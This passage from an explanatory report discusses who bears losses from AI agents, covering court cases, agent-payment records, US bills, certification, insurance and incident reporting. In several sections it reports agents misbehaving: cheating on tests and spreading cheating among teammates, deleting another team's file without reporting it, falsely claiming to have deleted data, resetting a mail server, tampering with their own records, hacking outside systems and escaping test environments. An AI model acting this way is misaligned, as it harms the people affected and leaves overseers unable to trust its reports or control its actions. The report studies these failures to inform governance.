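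The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also held that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another, so Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the policy page.

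Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to the airline.

The chatbot's error rate played no part in the tribunal's decision. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Evidence of thorough testing might have helped the airline show reasonable care, but the airline would still have told this customer something false.

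*Moffatt* offers other deployers limited guidance. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind higher courts, and the case concerned a chatbot that only made a statement, whereas an agent can act. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

In June 2026, a German court reached a similar result over the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and held Google liable, treating the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

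Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. He applies that rate to more than five trillion searches a year and calculates 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second. At that volume, Google can be sure that errors will occur, although it cannot know in advance which will defame someone. Schneier thinks the ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for the feature.

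### When a supplier does the deployer's work

*Moffatt* concerned the company that deployed the chatbot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a US federal court in California, tests whether the company that supplies an AI tool can also be liable. Derek Mobley and others allege that Workday's hiring software, which employers use to screen applicants, discriminated against them by race, age, disability and sex.

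The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The agent here is Workday the company, which allegedly used its software to do the employers' work.

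On June 22, 2026, the court also let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that under this law Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, without anyone first having to prove the employer liable. A supplier in that position could not leave all the responsibility with the businesses that bought its tool.

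Nobody has yet proved discrimination in the Workday case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the group that the court provisionally approved for the age claim in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the larger classes the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

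These are disparate-impact claims, which compare how a practice affects different groups, so an overall average is no defence. If a third of applicants are over 40, a tool that rejects half of all applicants might reject 40% of the younger ones and 70% of the older ones. Workday argues that the plaintiffs have no such comparison because the data the two sides exchanged does not include age. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. If nobody recorded which applications the software ranked, many applicants may be unable to prove they belong in the case, even if it ranked theirs.

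### Proving what the user authorised

Records matter just as much when an agent spends a user's money. A user who tells an agent to buy a particular coat has little ground for complaint when the coat arrives. Responsibility is less clear in an example from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments offer only partial guidance, since the user did ask for a hotel.

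Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a simpler dispute that is still hard to resolve. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Each company has an accurate record of its own part:

| Company | What its record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The instruction not to buy | What the shop accepted as permission |
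| Shop | An order from the user's account | The instruction not to buy |
| Payment service | A valid charge | The task that led to it |

The shop accepted the order because the agent presented an access token, data that proves it may use the account. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier for any purchase. The provider's system never sent the shop the limit on this task.

An agent's error rate is not enough to settle a dispute over whether a user approved a purchase. Suppose agents make 100,000 purchases, of which 100 go against the user's instructions, and all 100 users complain. Another 200 users approved a purchase, regretted it and now falsely claim that they never approved it. The payment service can use the error rate to estimate that a third of the 300 disputes are genuine, but it cannot tell which ones. Refunding everybody would reward the false claims, while refunding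 nobody would leave 100 users paying for the agent's mistakes.

Luitel proposes linking the records through a reference number for each task:

1. The provider turns the user's request into explicit limits, such as "no purchase", and the user approves them.
2. The provider digitally signs a record that connects the user's account, the agent, the task and those limits.
3. The task's reference number travels with every request the agent makes, including requests to other agents.
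4. The shop checks the signed limits before it accepts an order, and refuses one that breaks them.
5. Each company stores the reference number and the outcome in a form that reveals later changes.

In the example, the shop would have blocked the order. If it had not, the records would show whether the provider misstated the instruction or the shop ignored it. The last step matters because agents may tamper with their own records, as some did during the Hugging Face intrusion. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of this evidence, including the limits a user approved. The protocol does not determine who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the records.

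### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, such as shopping sites and social networks. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets the threshold at 50 million US customers or subscribers. Under that draft:

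- An agent must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request, except for records the user has told it to delete.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties.
- The US standards agency NIST must identify or develop technical standards for records that others can audit.

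The user in Luitel's example would see from these records that the agent had placed an order. But Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide a loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The exception for deleted records could also leave a user without evidence if they clear their history before noticing a charge.

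The bill would do little for a customer dealing with a retailer's refund agent, because that agent works for the retailer. It was before the Senate's commerce committee in the summer and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Whether agents owe users loyalty

The bill would also hold agents to duties somewhat like those of lawyers or financial advisers. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests ahead of their own. The draft forbids an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person. A provider could not remove these duties through its terms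 of service.

The case for such duties is that users give agents the kind of access they would give a trusted representative, and cannot watch every step. Cheong and colleagues accept that people will expect loyalty, but argue that current agents cannot provide it. They cite these findings from other researchers:

- Most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions favoured the sponsor.
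- One agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner made an urgent request.
- Another agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, which were still in its working memory.
- Another reset an entire mail server in order to delete one email.

Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. A law can forbid a provider from instructing its agent to favour sponsors, but it cannot make a model reliably recognise its owner. An agent that always obeyed its user would also be dangerous, because sometimes only the provider's restrictions stop an agent from helping with a crime. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, therefore want agents in high-stakes uses to refuse illegal instructions.

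Putting the duty on the provider is a good answer to much of this criticism. A company can owe a customer loyalty even if its software has no concept of loyalty, just as a bank owes duties that its cash machines do not understand. Warner's draft partly takes this approach by requiring providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules. For enforcement, it attributes an agent's violations to the provider only where there is a "pattern or practice". Error rates would matter because a regulator would have to decide how many disloyal purchases make a pattern. The provision might not help a single user with one bad purchase.

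Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, also in The Regulatory Review's survey, favour technical controls over rules modelled on human agents. They argue that software can constrain an agent more tightly than fear of a lawsuit constrains a person, and that an agent could explain its plan before acting so that the user can object. A payment limit supports their view, but explanations are less dependable. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

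### Who should bear the loss

Schneier would hold the deployer responsible. He argues that a company is liable for mistakes by the writers, lawyers or doctors it hires, and that excusing companies when they use AI would reward them for replacing those workers. The deployer also chooses the agent's tools, sets its payment limits and deals with the customer, who may not know which company made the model.

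Some scholars reach a similar result through the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues object that courts decide what falls within an employee's work partly by considering human failings and personal motives, which AI agents lack. The objection is weaker for a refund agent, because the retailer has given it a short list of tasks and issuing refunds is plainly one of them.

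If the deployer alone is held responsible, it may be unable to fix the fault. Suppose the rare fault described earlier, which affects one refund in 100,000, costs $2,000 each time. A retailer with 30,000 refunds a month loses about $7,200 a year to it, and 100 such retailers together lose $720,000. If the developer could fix the fault for $100,000, the repair would be well worth making, but no single retailer would have reason to pay for it. The developer would have reason to pay only if the retailers could pass their losses on to it or threaten to leave.

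Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they influence an agent from behind the scenes but fall outside the usual legal categories. She wants fiduciary duties to take account of them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Cheong and colleagues, however, warn against making everyone in the supply chain liable, including companies with little control over the result. If a developer advised against unlimited payments and a retailer allowed them, the developer could fairly object to covering the retailer's loss.

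The argument for leaving the loss with users comes from the law on human agents, which generally holds a principal responsible for acts they authorised, including honest mistakes. This is reasonable when a user approves a clearly stated price and later changes their mind, but hard to defend when the agent ignores an instruction, since the user cannot inspect or correct the model.

Shared liability is most useful when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan points out that AB 316 stops each company from blaming its AI, but does not determine how to divide the loss among them. Suppose a coordinating agent from Company X uses a payment agent from Company Y and an identity checker from Company Z, and a customer loses $2,000. A court puts 50% of the fault on X, 30% on Y and 20% on Z, and Y is bankrupt. Under the three rules that Srinivasan suggests legislators consider, the customer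 would recover different amounts:

| Rule | Customer recovers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own share of fault | $1,400 | X pays $1,000 and Z pays $400 |
| Joint and several liability | $2,000 | The customer can collect it all from X or Z, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's developer | $2,000 | X, unless it proves that another company was responsible |

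The presumption is the easiest rule for the customer, who needs to identify only one company. It also gives X a reason to choose partners that keep good records and can pay their share. But X may not have chosen its partners, because a coordinating agent can select other agents while it works. Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require a log of every handoff between agents that identifies each agent's developer. Without this log, a court has little basis for the percentages in the example.

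For ordinary consumer losses, the most workable arrangement is probably for the deployer to compensate the customer first and then recover what it can from its suppliers. The customer gets the money without having to prove which model or tool failed, and the companies can argue about that using the records they hold. This is fair to a small retailer that deploys an agent only if its contract with the developer lets it claim the money back. If the developer's standard terms rule that out, the retailer will pay for faults in a model it cannot examine or repair.

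## Certification, insurance and independent evaluation

A retailer that has to compensate customers before it can recover anything from its suppliers will probably want insurance, and an insurer will want evidence that the agent rarely makes expensive mistakes. The retailer's own test results may not be enough, because the retailer chose the definition of an error, the test cases, the judge and which results to report. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 refunds without an error. If the retailer runs that test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a report with no errors rises to 23%, and an outsider who sees only that report cannot tell how many times the test was run.

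A business buying an agent wants to know whether the version on sale is the one that was tested. An insurer wants to know how often it will have to pay and how much, while a regulator mostly wants to know whether the company is meeting its legal duties.

### What the certificates cover

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares it with older schemes:

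| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test the agent's behaviour? | Can a company get certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls on a particular agent | Yes, though documents alone can satisfy some controls | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | No | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing directly, as it is guidance on managing risk | No | No |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls on its services | No | It gets an auditor's report |

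An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 certification checks that a company has procedures for finding faults in its AI agents, but does not check the agents themselves for faults. A certified company could therefore still run an agent that overpays every foreign-currency refund. NIST released a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity in 2025 and began an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026, but neither yet gives deployers evidence of an agent's safety that they can show customers.

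In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the standards body BSI describes its part in AIUC-1 as an audit of policies, processes and operational controls, which the scheme combines with adversarial testing. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent's tool calls can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. The company seeking certification must also write plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, and name the people responsible for carrying them out.

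AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor discussed the tests on a podcast, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, whose summary mentions thousands of simulated attacks. If an agent withstood 3,000 of them without a failure, the 95% bound on its failure rate against attacks of that kind would be about 0.1%. That would be useful evidence about impostors, but it would not bound the rate of ordinary mistakes, such as refunding $90 instead of $60. The Cloud Security Alliance lists hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls among the things AIUC-1 tests. That refund would be an authorised tool call with the wrong amount, and it may not count as a hallucination either.

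Zeltser criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining an AI agent, which leaves the supplier to decide which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Zeltser also objects that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. A retailer buying a certified refund agent should check that the certificate covers the model version and payment tool it will use.

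The larger problem is that AIUC wrote the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on those certificates. The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for strictness may lose business. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and whose ratings proved too generous before the 2008 financial crisis.

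AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified bad agents. The rating agencies lacked this incentive, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. AIUC's insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which other firms can carry the risk. The incentive also applies only to insured losses, and a customer whose address an agent discloses may suffer harm that never becomes a claim.

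### How an insurer would price an agent

An insurer starts from the claims it expects to pay and adds its own costs:

premium = (expected number of claims × average payout) / (1 − share kept for costs and profit)

The retailer in the last section expected to lose $8,000 a year to wrong refunds. If an insurer keeps 40% of its premiums, full coverage for those losses would cost $8,000/0.6, or about $13,300 a year. The retailer would do better to pay for them itself. Insurance makes more sense for a loss that is rare but too large to bear. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the agent exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of $5 million. The expected claims are $5,000 a year, so the premium at the same rate is about $8,300.

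Halving either the frequency or the size of losses halves the premium, but a reduction in size is usually easier to prove. An insurer can confirm in an afternoon that the agent's login reaches only one customer's record at a time. It is much harder to show that the agent misuses its login less than once in 1,000 years.

Sparse claims data makes the frequency of leaks hard to estimate. Suppose 200 retailers have run similar agents for a year without a leak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak is about 1.5% a year, which would justify a premium of $125,000. The same record is also consistent with a chance of one in 1,000, which would justify a premium of only $8,300. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 retailer-years without a leak, such as 1,000 retailers for three years, and by then most of them would have changed models several times.

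An insurer takes on more risk when its customers share a model. An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects one claim a year and collects $8.3 million in premiums. If the leaks are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is about one in 9 million. Suppose instead that all 1,000 retailers use the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that would expose every database at once. If the chance of that update is also one in 1,000 a year, the average is still one claim a year, but the insurer would owe $5 billion when the update came. House insurers face the same problem with earthquakes, so they limit how many houses they cover in one city. An AI insurer could limit how many customers it covers on one model, but that would be hard because a few developers supply most of the market.

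Some insurers have prepared to exclude these losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to apply them. An exclusion in a general liability policy may matter less to the retailer than it appears, because those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not money sent to the wrong account. The retailer should also check its cyber and professional liability policies.

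Other companies sell specific cover and ask for test results first. AIUC relies on its simulated attacks. Armilla, a Canadian company whose policies Lloyd's underwriters back, launched a product in 2025 that can pay if a model's performance falls well below the level assessed at the start. This suits a deployer worried about a bad update, but it would not help one whose agent had always made the same rare, costly error, because the starting level would already include that error.

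### Gray Swan's cheating rates

A retailer choosing between models can also use public test results. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports results from its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly, or crosses a boundary to get it done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

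Each of 20 models attempted 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

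The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These figures don't give the rate at which an agent would cheat at a retailer, because most refunds probably offer nothing to gain by cheating. If one refund in 50 offers a shortcut, and the agent takes it as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios, a retailer with 30,000 refunds a month would see about five cases from GPT-6.2 Astra and 377 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ratio between the models carries over only if the retailer's shortcuts resemble Gray Swan's. A mean of 0.8% could come from an agent that never cheats in 24 scenarios and cheats in a fifth of its runs in the 25th. A retailer whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem even with the best model on the list.

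The deployer's instructions also affect how often a model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. Without any warning, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts passed honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened failure, cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some prompts made four of the models cheat more. An earlier NIST search found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from the same set of exercises. The two studies' figures have different denominators and come from different models, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any such rate as a property of the model alone.

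How an evaluation defines cheating can also produce differences in results. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When a file defined ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate of engine use under that definition could still be as high as 45%, but the change is too large to be due to chance. It supports Hoang's suggestion that the model had interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favour.

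Agents that work in teams may behave much worse than single agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A deployer whose agents read one another's work should therefore test them together, and remove rejected work from the shared record instead of just marking it.

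A low cheating rate also doesn't show that an agent is safe from other hazards. Models rank differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this measure. A refund agent reads messages from strangers, so its deployer may care more about prompt injection results than about reward hacking.

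Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data, so outsiders can check its averages. But it keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge whether a scenario is fair. The tracker is probably most useful for ruling out models. For example, a retailer has little reason to do its own tests on a model that cheats in half of its runs.

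### What independent evaluators need to see

Gray Swan can test a released model from outside, but it cannot find out what a developer's agents did during internal tests or why the developer let them continue. An evaluator needs access to the company for that. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic also planned to have METR review three cases in which Claude models began hacking outside systems during tests.

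METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of what such access has to include:

- **Complete records.** OpenAI's unredacted trajectories let the investigators reconstruct how the agents worked together.
- **Time.** Six days on site left too little time to verify what AI models had found in the evidence.
- **A wide enough period.** The investigators concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).
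- **The company's decisions.** The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change.
- **Protection from losing access.** METR acknowledged that concern about future invitations influenced its choices in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

Employee-level access would meet some of these needs, but it might not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's own employees did not put the evidence together. Singh, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, uses OpenAI's technical report to show how this happened. Security staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the intrusion and advised that the tests did not need to stop. The people who later led the response to the outage did not know the board existed, and the tests resumed.

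This is Singh's main evidence that detecting failures is not enough. Someone had detected this one, but no one both understood what it meant for the tests as a whole and had the job of stopping them. He compares it with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where, according to Diane Vaughan's study, each decision to accept a known fault made the next one easier. He wants a safety team that can refuse a restart until there is evidence that the safeguards will hold, and a written record of the reasons for every restart.

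Detection and authority both failed. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion, but that estimate comes from running the monitor on old records, and the monitor was not in use during the tests. Better detection alone might not have been enough, because the staff who got the earlier warning about the message board had weeks to stop the tests and did not. OpenAI now says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can allow it to resume. A retailer needs a similar rule. If an outside tester finds that the refund agent can pay strangers, a named person should have to switch off its payments or sign a statement explaining why not.

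### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The companies can withdraw a promise of access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced in July 2026, would turn part of it into a duty. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the ones above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
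|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

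Like ISO/IEC 42001, the annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own plan, although the government would set minimum requirements for the plan. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the precautions are good enough. The bill counts them as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It puts no number on either, so a developer that expected enormous benefits could argue for accepting a large risk.

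The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly meets Singh's demand. Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may, but need not, suspend the model's development or use. The bill leaves later regulations to decide when a developer must correct lesser faults. It does give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, because they can lose their licence if a model they approved proves unsafe, unless they had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

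Auditor independence remains a weak point because the developer still pays the auditor, much as in AIUC-1, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for improvements. OpenAI supports the verification requirement.

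The bill would not cover a retailer or give it any guidance on refunds. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, including incident reporting, but it would not affect state rules on how deployers use AI.

One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wanted a committee vote in September and hoped to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the AI AGENT Act, the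 FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Who has to report an incident

Some reporting duties already exist, though they fall mostly on developers:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, whom the deployer must inform immediately | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally August 2, 2026 |
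| EU AI Act, general models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. A company with such a system has to check which date applies. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but would not normally include a refund agent. If that agent showed a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer's duty to report would come from data protection law, which in the EU generally allows 72 hours to report.

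The definition of an incident determines what regulators hear about. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition, so the intrusion would more clearly count. The deadlines also start only when somebody discovers the incident, so a 15-day limit does not make detection any faster. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one of three Anthropic incidents went undetected for months.

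### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Between July 21 and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment. These are the dates of the disclosures, so they do not necessarily show a sudden deterioration. Companies may have looked harder for such incidents after OpenAI's announcement.

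The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks × incident rate × share of incidents reported

If agents do three times as many tasks and cause half as many incidents per task, but people report twice the share of those incidents, the number of reports triples even though the agents are twice as safe per task.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them by type and severity. It rated 121 of them (3.4%) as causing irreversible or critical harm. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, only 0.07% of the episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Different definitions may explain part of this fiftyfold difference, but people are also much more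 likely to post about a deleted database than about a wasted hour. The collection is a good source of test cases, since a retailer can read the 121 reports and ask whether its own agent could do the same. It cannot show how often to expect such failures, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

Aviation can publish accident rates because airlines count flight hours as well as accidents. Regulators could similarly ask developers and deployers to include in each incident report the number of tasks their agents have performed, which neither the EU's reporting duty nor California's requires. Three serious incidents in 60 million tasks would be a rate of 0.05 per million, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.13 per million if the incidents were independent and the company had found them all.
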